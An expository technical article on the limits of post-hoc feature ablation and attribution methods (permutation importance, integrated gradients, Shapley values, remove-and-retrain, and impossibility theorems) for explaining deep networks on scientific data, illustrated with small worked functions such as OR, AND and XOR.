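# Limits of post-hoc feature ablation and attribution for explaining deep networks trained on scientific data

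## What ablation and attribution compute on a trained network

Feature ablation and feature attribution are two widely used families of techniques for explaining a trained machine-learning model through its inputs. In ablation, an analyst removes or scrambles an input and measures how much the prediction or error changes. In attribution, the analyst gives each input a score for its share of a prediction. Engineers use these techniques to find faults in image and text classifiers. Scientists often use them in the hope of learning how a system works. They train a deep network, a model built from many layers of simple units with adjustable weights, on measurements of a system they only partly understand, and then study the scores.

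Each input, called a feature, is one measured quantity, such as a density, a pixel or a letter of DNA. Below, f is the function the trained network computes, x = (x1, …, xd) contains the feature values of one case, and f(x) is the network's prediction.

### Prediction, understanding and explanation

Sometimes a scientist needs only predictions. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes networks that replace slow physical simulations. The physicist wants the same output in a fraction of the computing time and has to know where the network stops being reliable, but does not need to know how it works internally.

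The situation is different when nobody has a good theory of the system and the network is the best description available. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) applies this point to current models of protein structure, which capture correlations extremely well but were not designed to find the variables and mechanisms that a theory can reuse elsewhere. Natural scientists mostly say they want understanding. *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (Roscher, Bohn and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the main goals of machine learning in the natural sciences, along with causal relationships and new insight.

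The scientist wants an understandable account of how the output relates to the input, including which quantities matter, in which direction, over what range and in what combination. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean working out at least roughly how the model gets from input to output, and "explainability" to mean connecting the result with what the field already knows (other authors define the two words differently). Gambhir's group thinks a discovery needs both, because numbers that nobody can relate to earlier knowledge are not enough. Roscher and colleagues had earlier taken much the same view, that feature scores become an explanation once somebody adds domain knowledge, which an algorithm usually cannot supply on its own.

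One way to get a readable explanation is to train only readable models, an approach called built-in, or intrinsic, interpretability. In a linear model, the prediction is a weighted sum, and the weights are the explanation. A small decision tree is a short series of questions. Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, allow somewhat more freedom. As Murphy and Bassett (2022) explain in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, the constraint that makes a model comprehensible usually also narrows the range of relationships it can represent.

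Post-hoc explanation examines a model after training, without changing how it is trained. The analyst can use any model and typically chooses the one that predicts best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field from this perspective. The goal is usually a functional understanding, which *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes as characterising the black box's behaviour without explaining its internal representations.

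In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a deep network is too complicated for this and has to be explained with a second, simpler model. That second model can be wrong about the network. An explanation's faithfulness is how correctly it reports what the model itself does. The question hardly comes up for a linear model, because the explanation and the model are the same object. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about networks that process language, warned that a yes-or-no standard of faithfulness may be unrealistically strict and asked for a graded one. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe only the network, not show whether the network has captured the natural system.

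Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation concerns one prediction. Samek and colleagues give the example of a small network that predicts a low compressive strength for one sample of concrete. A bar chart shows that little cement and a below-average age lower the prediction, while a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. It is hard to build one from local explanations because the important features can differ between samples, and reading thousands of bar charts takes a very long time.

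### Ablation

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the reasoning behind ablation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a circumstance is present with one where it is absent and everything else is the same. They found 26 published explanation methods that work by removing features. Three choices define each method: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the measurements.

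Removal is the awkward part, because a trained network expects a value in every slot. The simplest solution is to write in a fixed value r:

ablation score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xi replaced by r)

Common choices for r are zero and the feature's average over the data. Many scientists rescale every feature to an average of zero before training, which makes the two choices the same. In images, the analyst may grey out or blur a patch, which is called occlusion.

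Shuffling avoids picking a single value. The analyst permutes the values of feature j across the dataset, so that each case receives the value of some other case, and compares the average error before and after. With L for the error measure, Y for the true outcome and X̃j for the shuffled feature, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score as

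importance of j = E( L(Y, f(X̃j, all other features)) ) − E( L(Y, f(X)) )

where E means the average over the data. Shuffling preserves the feature's own distribution and destroys its connection with the outcome. It also destroys its connection with the other features, so the network may receive combinations that never occur, a snowy day at thirty degrees for instance. Conditional shuffling is a repair: the replacement for xj comes only from values that are plausible given the rest of the case.

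In the last variant, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, the analyst trains the model with and without feature j and takes the difference in error. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for such measures, notes that refitting takes more computation than perturbation, since perturbation needs one fitted model and refitting needs another for every feature tested.

Shuffling and refitting measure different things, though both are called feature importance. Shuffling keeps the trained network and removes information it had learned to use. Refitting trains a new network without feature j, and this network can use the remaining features to make up for the loss. The score therefore measures what feature j adds to the rest of the data and depends little on how the original network works. Ewald and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of bicycle rentals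 on 731 days, described by 12 features. Their model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), accounts for about 90% of the variance on test data. Both methods place temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since recording began among the six most important features, but they rank them differently and disagree about which feature matters most. In the simulations in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), conditional shuffling and refitting ranked the features similarly, which suggests that much of this kind of disagreement comes from the impossible combinations of feature values that unrestricted shuffling creates.

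### Attribution

The cheapest attribution is the gradient. For each feature it is the slope

∂f/∂xi, taken at x,

the rate at which the prediction changes when xi increases a little and the other features stay put. Software for training networks computes these slopes anyway. But a slope describes a change in the prediction, and Montavon and colleagues warn against taking it as an explanation of the prediction itself: for a network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car, and leaves open what makes it a car now. A common adjustment is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. For a linear model without a constant term, the products add up exactly to the prediction.

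When a function is nonlinear, its gradient can miss a feature entirely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, x. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no credit, although only x could have raised the prediction. In deep networks, the gradient can also be noisy. Samek and colleagues fed a well-known image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and found that the gradient of the "barbell" output fluctuated much faster than the output itself.

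Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper, deals with flat regions by collecting slopes along the whole way to x. The way has to begin somewhere, and the starting point is the baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent. The score of feature i is

IGi = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to x. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline to x. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

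They argue for a baseline from the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For image networks they suggest a black image, and more generally an input whose prediction is close to zero. Scientific measurements rarely have such a neutral value. Zero degrees means a cold day and zero density means a vacuum, so both values carry information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the baselines people use instead: the average of the data, samples drawn from the training set, or a purpose-built reference such as a blurred version of the image.

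Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the prediction when the network has only the features in the set S. Feature i's contribution to S is v(S with i added) − v(S), and its Shapley value is a weighted average of that contribution over all sets that leave i out:

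φi = Σ over S of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

where |S| is the number of features in S. The weights look forbidding, but they have a simple meaning. Put the features into the model one at a time in random order, and note how much the prediction moves when i arrives. The average movement over all possible orders is φi.

The formula does not specify how to compute v(S), so one must again choose how to remove features. One can train a separate network for every set of features, fill in the missing features from a baseline, or average the prediction over values drawn from the data, either regardless of the features that are present or conditional on them. SHAP, the version that Lundberg and Lee made popular, defines v(S) as the conditional average, though its usual approximation treats the features as independent. It starts from the average prediction over the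 data, so the data as a whole serve as the baseline. Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their additive type with three properties they considered desirable, which greatly improved the method's standing. As Sarpong and Commey point out, this uniqueness holds once v is fixed, and the choice of v often affects the scores most. With 20 features there are over a million sets to evaluate, so software estimates the scores from a sample of the orders.

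Integrated gradients and Shapley values share a property called completeness. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction:

φ1 + φ2 + … + φd = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up all the slopes along a path gives the total rise. Shapley values satisfy it because, in each order of adding features, the separate changes in prediction add up to the change from the empty set to the full one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits completeness with giving the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 4, for example, is four units of prediction. Completeness fixes only the total, not how it is split among the features.

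### The same function under each method

A function with two features is enough to show where the methods part. Take

f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x1·x2

at the point (1, 2), with the baseline (0, 0). The prediction is 3 + 2 = 5 and the baseline's prediction is 0, so there are 5 units to explain. The term 3·x1 supplies 3 of them and belongs to x1 alone. The other 2 come from the product x1·x2, an interaction, in which the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other.

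Zero-ablation of x1 reduces the output from 5 to f(0, 2) = 0, a drop of 5. Zero-ablation of x2 reduces it to f(1, 0) = 3, a drop of 2. The drops sum to 7, more than the original output of 5, because ablating either feature removes the product term, so both scores include it in full.

The slopes are 3 + x2 = 5 for x1 and x1 = 1 for x2. Multiplying each slope by its feature's value gives 5 and 2, the same as ablation. The two methods agree here because f is a straight line in each feature when the other stays fixed, but they don't agree in general.

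For integrated gradients, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) runs through the points (α, 2α). The slope for x1 along this path is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and x1 increases by 1, so its score is 4. The slope for x2 is α, which averages ½, and x2 increases by 2, so its score is 1.

With two features, the Shapley value of each is its average contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. If x1 is added first, it raises the prediction from 0 to 3, and x2 then raises it to 5, so x1 contributes 3 and x2 contributes 2. If x2 is added first, the prediction stays at 0 until x1 raises it to 5, so x1 contributes 5 and x2 contributes 0. The Shapley values are 4 for x1 and 1 for x2.

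| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 1 | 5 |

These numbers are all correct. Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree because, from a zero baseline, both divide a plain product equally among its features. They can disagree on other interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros. Because x1 is always the smaller feature along the straight path, integrated gradients credits it with the whole prediction, while the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

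The baseline matters at least as much as the method. Suppose that both features of f average 1 in the data, and the analyst takes (1, 1) as the baseline. The prediction at the baseline is now 4, which leaves one unit to explain, and ablation, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1. x1 previously received most of the attribution, but it now receives none because its value in this case equals its average. Sarpong and Commey show a similar change for the plain product x1·x2 at (1, 1), where moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1. They treat both answers as valid, each for its own comparison, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

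### A complaint and a criterion

In *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, Murphy and Bassett (2022) complain that when scientists use deep networks, interpretability generally shrinks to post-hoc explanation, for example through "limited-scope feature ablation or feature attribution methods". The scientist gets a list of scores rather than the relationship the network was trained to find.

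The small function above largely supports them. The function g(x1, x2) = 4·x1 + ½·x2 has no interaction, but at (1, 2) with a zero baseline, its integrated gradients are 4 and 1 and so are its Shapley values, just as for f. Someone who sees only those two numbers cannot tell whether x2 modifies the effect of x1 or the two features simply add up. An analyst who scored many cases would notice that the score of x1 changes with x2 under f but not under g. This difference is easy to spot with two features, but finding it among a hundred would take substantial research.

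The complaint about missing interactions is less fair to the wider family of methods. Some methods in Covert and colleagues' catalogue select whole sets of features, and Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of the Shapley value that score pairs and larger groups. These extensions do report interactions, but their output can be long, since a hundred features form 4,950 pairs. Sundararajan and colleagues also introduced integrated gradients as an aid to debugging networks, extracting rules from them and letting users engage with them, which is a more modest aim than revealing a law of nature.

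Murphy and Bassett's own standard is successive approximation. People can hold only a little in mind at once, so a comprehensible account has to start with a crude version of the relationship and gradually add detail until it is complete. This is easy to do by hand for f. If the features vary independently and x2 averages 1, the best account that uses x1 alone is "the output is about four times x1". The next is "the multiplier is three plus x2". Together, these two sentences describe the entire function, including the interaction, and a reader who stops after the first still has something true and useful. To get such a sequence from a deep network, Murphy and Bassett propose the distributed information bottleneck, a training method that penalizes the network for the information it takes from each feature. In the later paper, they describe interpreting a spectrum of approximate models, from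 coarse to fine, instead of a single trained network.

This criterion is plausible and matches how physics is usually taught, but it is largely an assertion. Murphy and Bassett cite research on working memory to support the limit on human attention, but they demonstrate their method on logic circuits, images and a simulated glass, not on readers. An experiment could settle whether scientists understand a relationship better from a graded series of approximations than from a good set of scores, but their experiments did not test this.

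## What removing features one at a time can miss

The smallest functions for testing ablation have two features, each either 0 or 1. A table of the four possible inputs and their outputs describes such a function completely, so it is clear what a correct explanation must contain.

| x1 | x2 | x1 OR x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 XOR x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
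| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OR gives 1 when at least one feature is 1, AND when both are, and XOR ("exclusive or") when exactly one is.

### OR, AND and XOR

The OR function outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). With zero as the baseline, setting either x1 or x2 to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other feature is still 1, so both ablation scores are 0. An analyst who trusts these scores will conclude that neither feature matters, although setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. With AND at the same point, removing either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, so both scores are 1 and their sum is twice the output.

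A network with a single hidden unit can behave like OR. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which the unit's signal reaches its limit when one input is on. When both inputs are on, switching off either one leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient for each is zero, so ablation and gradients both miss the two features. One of the paper's applications was genomics, where a common test mutates a DNA sequence in the computer, one position at a time, and records how the prediction changes. If a sequence contains two copies of a binding site and the network needs only one, this test can miss both.

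Removing features one after another, without putting them back, helps only partly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that when either of two features is enough for the prediction (a logical OR), the first one removed looks useless and the other gets all the credit.

Shapley values avoid this problem by averaging over both orders in which the features can be added. For OR, the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each averages ½. For AND, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again averages ½. These scores are fair in both cases, but they are identical even though the two rules have opposite practical consequences. If x1 and x2 were genes that drive a disease, blocking one of them would stop the disease under AND but have no effect under OR.

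Testing features one at a time can mislead even when the analyst retrains the network. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are independent fair coin flips and the outcome is their XOR. A network with both features can be right every time, but a network with only one is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Each feature therefore appears worthless when tested alone, yet removing either one from the pair lowers accuracy by the full 50 percentage points that the pair had gained. If x2 is instead a copy of x1 and the outcome equals both, each feature alone predicts perfectly, and removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy. Shapley values for a single prediction don't solve the XOR problem either. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), adding the first feature raises the output to 1 and adding the second returns it to 0, so each feature's average contribution is zero.

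Redundancy (several features carrying the same information about the target) can reduce a feature's leave-one-out score to zero even when the network depends heavily on that feature. Interaction makes the scores add up to more than the features' combined effect, as it did for the product x1·x2 earlier. A score of zero means that the network can do without the feature when the others are present, but the network may still use it.

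### How many tests a complete ablation needs

For two features the cure is obvious. Test each alone, then both together, and the results contain the whole table. With d features there are 2^d subsets to keep or remove, and the numbers get out of hand quickly. For 100 features:

| Features removed together | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| Any number | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

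A computer that evaluated the network a million times a second would need about 40 quadrillion years to complete the last row for a single prediction. If the network has to be retrained for each combination and training takes an hour, the pairs take about 200 days on one machine and the triples more than 18 years.

If any one of three features is enough for the prediction, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and only removing all three shows that the prediction depends on them. The same can happen with larger groups, so there is no group size at which it is safe to stop testing. It may be reasonable to hope that structure this hard to detect is rare in natural systems, but that hope has to rest on knowledge of the system, because the tests cannot justify it.

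### Inputs that cannot occur

The calculations so far take for granted that f(1, 0) is a sensible thing to ask about. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) ever occur, with outcomes 0 and 1. OR fits these data perfectly. So does AND, and so does the average of the two features. Ablating x1 at (1, 1) gives 0 for OR, 1 for AND and ½ for the average. The data do not favour any of the three, so the score depends entirely on how the network happened to fill in a combination it never saw. (Partly for this reason, rankings of correlated features tend to be unstable.)

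In *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler object to any explanation that combines values from different observations, because the result may be unlikely, physically impossible or even logically impossible. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeat two examples from that literature: retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The network still returns a number for such a person. That number shows how the network behaves, which can matter to someone worried that it will receive corrupted data, but we can learn little about people from it.

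How much harm this does in practice was for a long time unclear. The best-known demonstration is a simulation by the statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, later joined by Siyu Zhou. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, generated outcomes from a formula they knew:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise

Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and all were independent except x1 and x2, whose correlation was set to either 0 or 0.9. In each of 50 repetitions, a random forest and a small neural network with 20 hidden units were trained on 2,000 newly drawn points, and each feature was then shuffled in turn. When the features were independent, the importance ranking matched the order of the coefficients. When the correlation was 0.9, both models ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, which have the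 same coefficient, and often above x9, whose coefficient is larger. A linear model fitted to the same data still ranked the features correctly.

As the linear model shows, shuffling correlated features is harmless when the model has the right form everywhere. Shuffling gives misleading importance scores when the features are correlated and the model is also flexible. Hooker and Mentch reduced the problem to an outcome that depends only on x1, with an irrelevant feature x2 correlated with x1 at 0.9. The real points lie along the diagonal of a square, and shuffling scatters them over the whole square. In the empty corners, the forest averages over distant points from both ends of the diagonal, so its prediction changes with x2 and x2 wrongly appears important. A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind erred differently, giving similar predictions near the diagonal but diverging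 away from it.

The size of the error depends on the model. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature design, their random forest again inflated the importance of x1 and x2, but their neural network, which explained about 99% of the variance, scored them close to what they get when the features are independent. The most extreme results came from an old dataset of Boston house prices and a linear regression with added products of feature pairs, which can predict enormous values outside its data. Shuffling gave the zoning variable an importance of about 220, more than twice the variance of the prices. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72. For one entry with a predicted price of 6.0 (thousand dollars), SHAP assigned the property-tax rate a contribution of 448, based partly on a predicted price of about minus one million dollars. The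 neural network trained on the same data was much less affected. Its most important features were the same with or without the restriction, although unrestricted shuffling raised the importance of the top one by about 300%.

### Retraining after removal

One way to address the problem that a network has never seen inputs with missing features is to train a network on such inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test attribution methods in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (this is Sara Hooker, not the statistician of the permutation study). In their test, called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, an attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets. The experimenter replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its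 accuracy. The better the ranking, the further the accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues applied the test to three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each altered version.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, the network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly. In the control condition, which removed a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on images with 90% of their pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on, rather than from lost information. Using the drop without retraining to judge the importance of those pixels would greatly overstate it.

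Under this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over those copies, did far better than random. For some years people took this as strong evidence about which attributions to trust.

But this test, like any that involves refitting, measures how well a model can predict without the removed features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the attributions describe the original network, not the retrained one, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very likely informed the original network. Unchanged accuracy is much harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues describe a network that relies on x1 alone, although x2 would have served equally well. If an attribution method correctly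 identifies x1 and the experimenter removes it, the new network learns to use x2 and accuracy stays the same, so the correct attribution fails the test.

A high score can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each picture in a collection of bird photographs, neither of which uses the network. The retrained network was 71% accurate after random scattered pixels were deleted, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle was deleted. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a missing rectangle may have contained the bird. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real attribution methods. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Sara Hooker's group had noticed that its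 two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects, so the shape of the deleted region may explain some of their success. Measurements in which neighbouring values are redundant, such as spectra or weather maps, could produce the same bias, though Song and colleagues tested only photographs.

Retraining can still be useful to a scientist, who may care more about the data than about one particular network. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the later version of the permutation study, proves that this distinction disappears in an ideal case. If the network already gives the best possible prediction and the error measure is squared error, conditional shuffling and refitting both measure how much worse the best prediction becomes without the feature, up to a constant factor. Real networks only approximate this ideal case.

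Shuffling a feature before retraining can also make an uninformative feature look important. The study added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but contained no further information about the outcome. For these features, a significance test based on shuffling and refitting should have had a false positive rate of about 5%, but in many settings the rate was much higher. Drawing replacement values from the correct conditional distribution brought it back to about 5%.

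### Groups, conditional sampling and interaction scores

The simplest fix is to remove related features together. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* recommends removing pairs of features and refitting the model as the most reliable check its authors knew for correlated features, because individual scores can't be combined to give the joint importance. But the analyst has to know which groups to try. Scientists often do, because they know that certain wavelengths belong to the same absorption line or certain genes to the same pathway.

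Results from removing features in groups are also easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) describes removing groups of internal activity components, not inputs, from a large network trained on measurements of individual cells. Removing two components together had on average 74% of the summed effect of removing each separately. For three components from the same biological pathway, the figure was 59%. Of 5,000 effects measured in 8 triples, 94.1% fell short of the sum and 0.14% exceeded it. The paper interprets the shortfall as redundancy and concludes that the network has no gates that require several components at once.

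The four-row table suggests the opposite reading. Removing both inputs of an AND has the same effect as removing one, so the joint effect is 50% of the sum of the separate effects. Removing both inputs of an OR has a large effect even though removing either one alone has none, so a true backup makes the joint effect larger than the sum. AND gates make it smaller than the sum, and thresholds in the network can too. The measurements may be sound, but they cannot exclude the gates that the paper says are absent.

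Conditional sampling, which draws only plausible replacements, avoids impossible inputs but needs a second model, of the features themselves. Sarpong and Commey note that it keeps the inputs close to real data but requires estimating conditional averages in many dimensions. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that their two procedures reproduce the true distribution if the dependence between features has a particular bell-curve form (a Gaussian copula). The house-price data evidently do not have this form, since one procedure lowered the zoning variable's importance from 220 to 0.72, while the other lowered it only to 54. Mase and colleagues avoid the second model by comparing each case only with real cases that resemble it, but there may be few such cases when there are many features.

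The difficulty with OR returns even with perfect conditional sampling. In the ten-feature simulation, the correct conditional importance of x1 is 0.167 when the features are independent. At a correlation of 0.9 it drops to 0.033, because x2 then carries most of the information in x1. x1 now ranks below x7, which has an importance of 0.044 even though its coefficient is half as large. As the correlation approaches 1, the score for x1 approaches zero. Although the score correctly measures what x1 adds beyond the other features, it is a poor guide to how y depends on x1.

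Interaction scores address the confusion between OR and AND directly. For two features at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the usual score is

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is −1 for OR, +1 for AND and −2 for XOR. With more features, SHAP interaction values average this difference over the sets of other features that may be present. Unless the sampling is conditional, each average again depends on inputs that may never occur.

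The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which features can be added, but the information about order can also be kept. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) adds features in many random orders, as software for Shapley values does, and records which feature in each pair came first. Two features are redundant (OR) if only the one added first contributes, and they work together (AND) if they contribute mainly when added second. Making this distinction takes little extra computation.

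Pairwise interactions can still cancel when averaged over contexts. The majority of three features, for example, is 1 when at least two of them are 1. At (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 and x2 behave like AND when x3 is absent, with an interaction of +1, and like OR when x3 is present, with an interaction of −1. The average interaction is zero for every pair, and each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. The plain average (x1 + x2 + x3)/3 has the same Shapley values and average interactions, so these scores cannot distinguish the two functions.

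*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proposes three numbers for each feature instead of one. The unique part is the smallest gain in accuracy the feature brings in any context. The redundant part is the gain it brings alone minus that smallest gain. The synergistic part, available only in combination with other features, is the largest gain it brings in any context minus the gain it brings alone. OR at (1, 1) then correctly comes out as fully redundant and AND as fully synergistic. But the majority function gets the same three numbers as AND, because a feature that brings no gain alone has zero redundancy under this definition. Finding the smallest and largest gains exactly also requires searching every context, and with a hundred features there are 2^99 contexts for each one.

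Building up the context one feature at a time takes less computation. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) uses a similar search to divide a leave-one-out score into a part due to the feature itself, a redundant part and a synergistic part, and names the features responsible. *Cooperative effects in feature importance of individual patterns* (2025) extends the method to single cases and applies it to air pollutants and Alzheimer's disease. For a hundred features, the search takes at most 4,950 comparisons per feature in each direction, which is feasible with a fast model. But it can miss effects that appear only when several features are added together. If the outcome is the XOR of three coin flips, adding just one of the other coins to the context doesn't make the first coin informative, so the search can stop before it reaches the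 pair that would.

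## Theorems on what attribution scores reveal about a model

Each failure described so far involves a particular function, dataset or way of removing features, so a better scoring rule might still avoid it. A theorem can exclude that possibility for a whole family of rules. Researchers have proved several such limits since 2022, but these are easy to overstate because they depend heavily on their conditions.

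### One score, two opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. An analyst has a yes-or-no question about how a network behaves near an input x, such as whether the prediction rises when feature j increases slightly, or whether it depends on feature j there at all. The analyst must answer from the attribution scores without seeing the network. The test's sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct. Each is calculated for the model that makes that probability lowest.

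An analyst who ignores the scores and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For guessing of this sort the two always add up to 1, so a test is useful only if its total is higher. Bilodeau's group proves that if the attribution method is complete and linear, then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

however cleverly the analyst uses the scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete (their scores add up to the change in prediction from the baseline). They are also linear, which means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for the separate models.

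The proof also needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough for a model to behave in any chosen way near x and do something else further away, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Second, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does when it is the whole dataset.

The idea is easiest to follow for a model that is a sum of functions of single features, f1(x1) + … + fd(xd). Completeness and linearity then leave only one possible score for feature j:

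φj = fj(xj) − (average of fj over the baseline)

(This uses one more fact, that a function of feature j alone gives no credit to the other features. It holds for integrated gradients, and for SHAP when the replacement values ignore correlations.) Now one can build a model to order:

1. Choose any behaviour for fj near xj, whether rising, falling or flat. This fixes fj(xj).
2. Choose any number s as the score.
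3. Away from xj, raise or lower fj by a constant h. If a share p of the baseline lies there, the baseline average changes by p·h and the score by −p·h, so some value of h makes the score equal to s.
4. Join the pieces with steep ramps, correct h for any baseline points on the ramps, and do the same for the other features.

The finished model has the chosen behaviour near x and the chosen scores. Two models can therefore have identical scores even though the prediction rises with feature j in one and falls in the other. However the analyst uses the scores, the probability q of answering yes is the same for both models. Sensitivity is then at most q and specificity at most 1 − q, which proves the theorem.

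This can happen with ordinary functions. Take f(x) = x² − x at x = 1, with a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The slope is 2x − 1 = 1, so a small increase in x raises the prediction. The prediction is 0 at x = 1, and 1.44 and −0.16 at the two baseline values, which average 0.64. The attribution is therefore 0 − 0.64 = −0.64, the value completeness requires when there is only one feature. The straight line g(x) = −0.64·x has a prediction of −0.64 at x = 1 and a baseline average of 0, so its attribution is also −0.64, but its slope is negative. An analyst who sees −0.64 cannot tell whether increasing x would raise or lower the prediction.

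Other quadratics behave the same way. With this baseline, x² − c·x has slope 2 − c at x = 1 and attribution 0.36 − c, so the signs disagree for every c between 0.36 and 2. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a proposition about a family of simple functions that includes x² − x. Their proof relies on the baseline averaging zero, as ±0.8 does.

These results show only that the confusion is possible. To test how often it occurs in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, ten times each, and measured how well attribution scores answered questions about local behaviour. SHAP and integrated gradients often performed close to random guessing. Simple gradients did better in some of the tests. They are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them. Their better performance is not surprising for questions about small changes, because a gradient directly measures the effect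 of a small change.

### Narrow questions and direct evaluation

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case figures, so a single awkward model can lower them. Someone who knows more about the model can infer more from its scores. If the model is linear, for instance, the score of feature j is its weight times the difference between xj and the baseline average, so dividing by that difference recovers the weight exactly. Knowing that a deep network is nearly linear around the data would help in the same way, but establishing that requires more than the scores.

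For a sum of one-feature functions, φj is the amount by which feature j's value moves the prediction away from its baseline average. The score of −0.64 is correct in this sense for both functions above, but it does not measure the effect of changing x.

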